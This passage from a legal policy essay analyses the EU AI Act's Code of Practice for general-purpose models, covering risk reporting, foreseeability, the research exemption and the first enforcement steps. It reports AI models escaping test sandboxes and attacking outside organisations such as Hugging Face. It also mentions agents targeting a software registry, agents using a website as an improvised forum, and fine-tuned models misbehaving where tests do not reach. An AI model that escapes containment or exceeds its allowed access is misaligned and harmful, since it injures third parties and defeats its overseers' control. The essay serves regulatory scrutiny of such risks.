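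The results go into the Model Report, in which the provider explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has good reason to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example because of new tools, further training, more computation per answer, near misses, or better testing methods. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months. Discovering an ability in an unchanged model can require a new full risk assessment under the Code, whereas for high-risk systems the same discovery does not require a new conformity assessment.

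The Code's Recital (g) also refers to the precautionary principle, which EU judges have used to decide what public authorities may do. Samwald and colleagues apply it to companies, particularly for risks where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". In practice, they conclude only that providers should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Extrapolation rarely shows which abilities a new model will gain, so a provider that did nothing else would be taking few precautions.

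### Where foreseeability returns

Although the Code requires providers to look for the unexpected, it relies on reasonable foresight in several places:

| Provision | What the provider has to foresee |
|---|---|
| Recital (b) | The systems, software and computing resources with which people will use the model |
| Measure 1.1 | When it will have a model above the highest tier reached so far |
| Measure 1.3 | Whether a change in how it develops models will make a risk unacceptable |
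| Measure 4.2 | Whether an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable |
| Measure 7.2 | When its reasons for considering the risks acceptable would no longer hold |
| Appendix 2.2 | Whether a model could cause harm in a materially different way from one already considered safe |

Recital (b) matters most for scaffolding. Under it, assessments should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the design of the system around the model, other software that people may combine with it, and the computation available when it answers. A model maker should therefore expect customers to connect its model to web browsers and programming tools, as they already do, but it need not predict types of software that nobody has invented. This limit resembles the one in Article 3(13)'s definition of misuse and raises the same difficulty, which is that familiar tools can produce unexpected results.

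Under most of the other provisions, whether a provider has to act early depends on what it foresees. If it foresees that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must prepare for it. It still has to test and monitor if it does not foresee the risk, so a poor forecast leaves it less time to prepare but does not end its duties.

Under Appendix 2.2, by contrast, failing to foresee something can reduce a provider's duties. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one if the provider foresees no materially different scenario, the model scores no higher on quick standard tests, and there are no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The provider can then skip outside testing and give independent evaluators less access. This saves effort on minor updates. But a fine-tuned version could have the same test scores as the original and still behave badly in situations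 the tests do not cover, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The Code requires a wide safety margin where the provider lacks information, but this helps only if the provider realises that information is missing.

### Uncertainty under the name of risk

Carey argues that the Act uses the term "systemic risk" for what is really uncertainty. Lawmakers could identify the models that worried them but could not confidently predict what those models would do. On this view, the rules apply the language of risk management, such as probabilities and acceptable levels of risk, to something nobody can measure.

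The criticism fits parts of the Code well. Measure 3.4 requires the provider to estimate "the probability and severity of harm", although nobody has data on how often an AI model causes a nuclear accident. The Code lets the provider answer with a word such as "moderate", which may be an honest summary of expert opinion or may hide that the experts don't know. If two companies both report "moderate", a regulator cannot tell whether the companies mean the same thing by it.

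Providers can meet most of the duties without a reliable estimate of how likely harm is. The 10²⁵ threshold is based on training compute, which developers can calculate. Open-ended testing, trigger points, margins and monitoring are sensible responses to uncertainty, whatever the law calls it. The name matters more when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, because that decision requires some estimate of the danger. The Code requires the provider to explain its assumptions, which is better than requiring a precise number that the provider would have to invent.

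The provider's freedom to make that decision is a separate problem. Under the Code, it defines its own tiers, writes its own scenarios, chooses the size of its margin and picks its outside evaluators. A company that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to set the next tier higher. The AI Office doesn't approve the Model Report before release. It generally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but if the provider supplies an interim version, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later.

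Fixed rules would have problems too, because they could quickly go out of date. AISI expected its hardest cyber range to last much longer than it did, so a capability limit written into law in early 2026 might have been out of date by the end of the year. The provider also knows its model better than anyone at the AI Office. Its discretion is limited because it must justify its choices in documents that the AI Office can read without redactions. The AI Office can also demand more information, test the model itself and order changes. These powers make the provider's discretion easier to accept, as long as the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge weak justifications.

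### The first enforcement test

The first test of these powers came within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

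Neither company could easily claim that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. The Code, which both had signed, had listed cyberattacks and loss of control among its four fixed risks a year earlier. The exact way each model got out may have surprised its developers, but containing a model during a hacking test is an obvious precaution. The dispute has therefore mainly been about whether the Act covers such tests.

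The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers. The Commission asked how they protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. Companies must answer such requests, and the Commission can eventually fine those that don't.

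In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

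On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. The companies could object to a fine for something that happened before then. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the provider never corrected.

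### Deciding what counts as a serious incident

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not formally report a second incident, which became known when independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI described the agents' tasks as harmless and could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

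Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" rather narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. The Code allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. It defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Providers must consider near misses in their risk assessments but do not have to report each one separately. The provider must therefore decide whether an odd event is a serious incident, a near miss or neither, often before it understands what happened.

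*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. That would weaken the Code's approach to surprises, which relies on companies learning from one another's incidents. Providers that expect bad publicity also have little reason to volunteer doubtful cases. The Commission has tried to reduce that fear by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

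### The research exemption

The companies' best legal argument rests on Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act's scope. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, likewise reads Article 2(8) as excluding experiments, initial training and later training before a model is deployed. Apollo thinks the exemption ends at any deployment, including use inside the company, though it sees some uncertainty about how the Act treats general-purpose models that companies use only internally.

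Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) supports this view because it covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its release and use. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would lose most of its meaning. The companies can reply that developers often keep training a model after release, so the word would still have some effect.

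The exemption may also depend on which version of a model escaped. It covers activity before a model goes on the market, so it is harder to apply to a test of a released model than an unreleased one. The Commission could cite the last sentence of Article 2(8), which excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this argument is weak. The Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, not for laboratory tests that go wrong.

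Virkkunen has said the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The European Commission also considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover agents. This may well be right, but it doesn't answer the companies' argument, because a product can fit the definitions and still qualify for the exemption.

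The Commission has a good case for examining how a provider assessed the risks of any model it later released. That assessment has to cover risks from development, and an escape during testing is important evidence about them. The case for fining a company over a test of a model it never releases is much weaker. If the courts agree, the Act's protection will be weakest during the first tests of a new model, when its developer knows least about what it can do. The developer would still have to obey other laws, including those against hacking, because Article 2(8) requires exempt research to comply with the rest of EU law.
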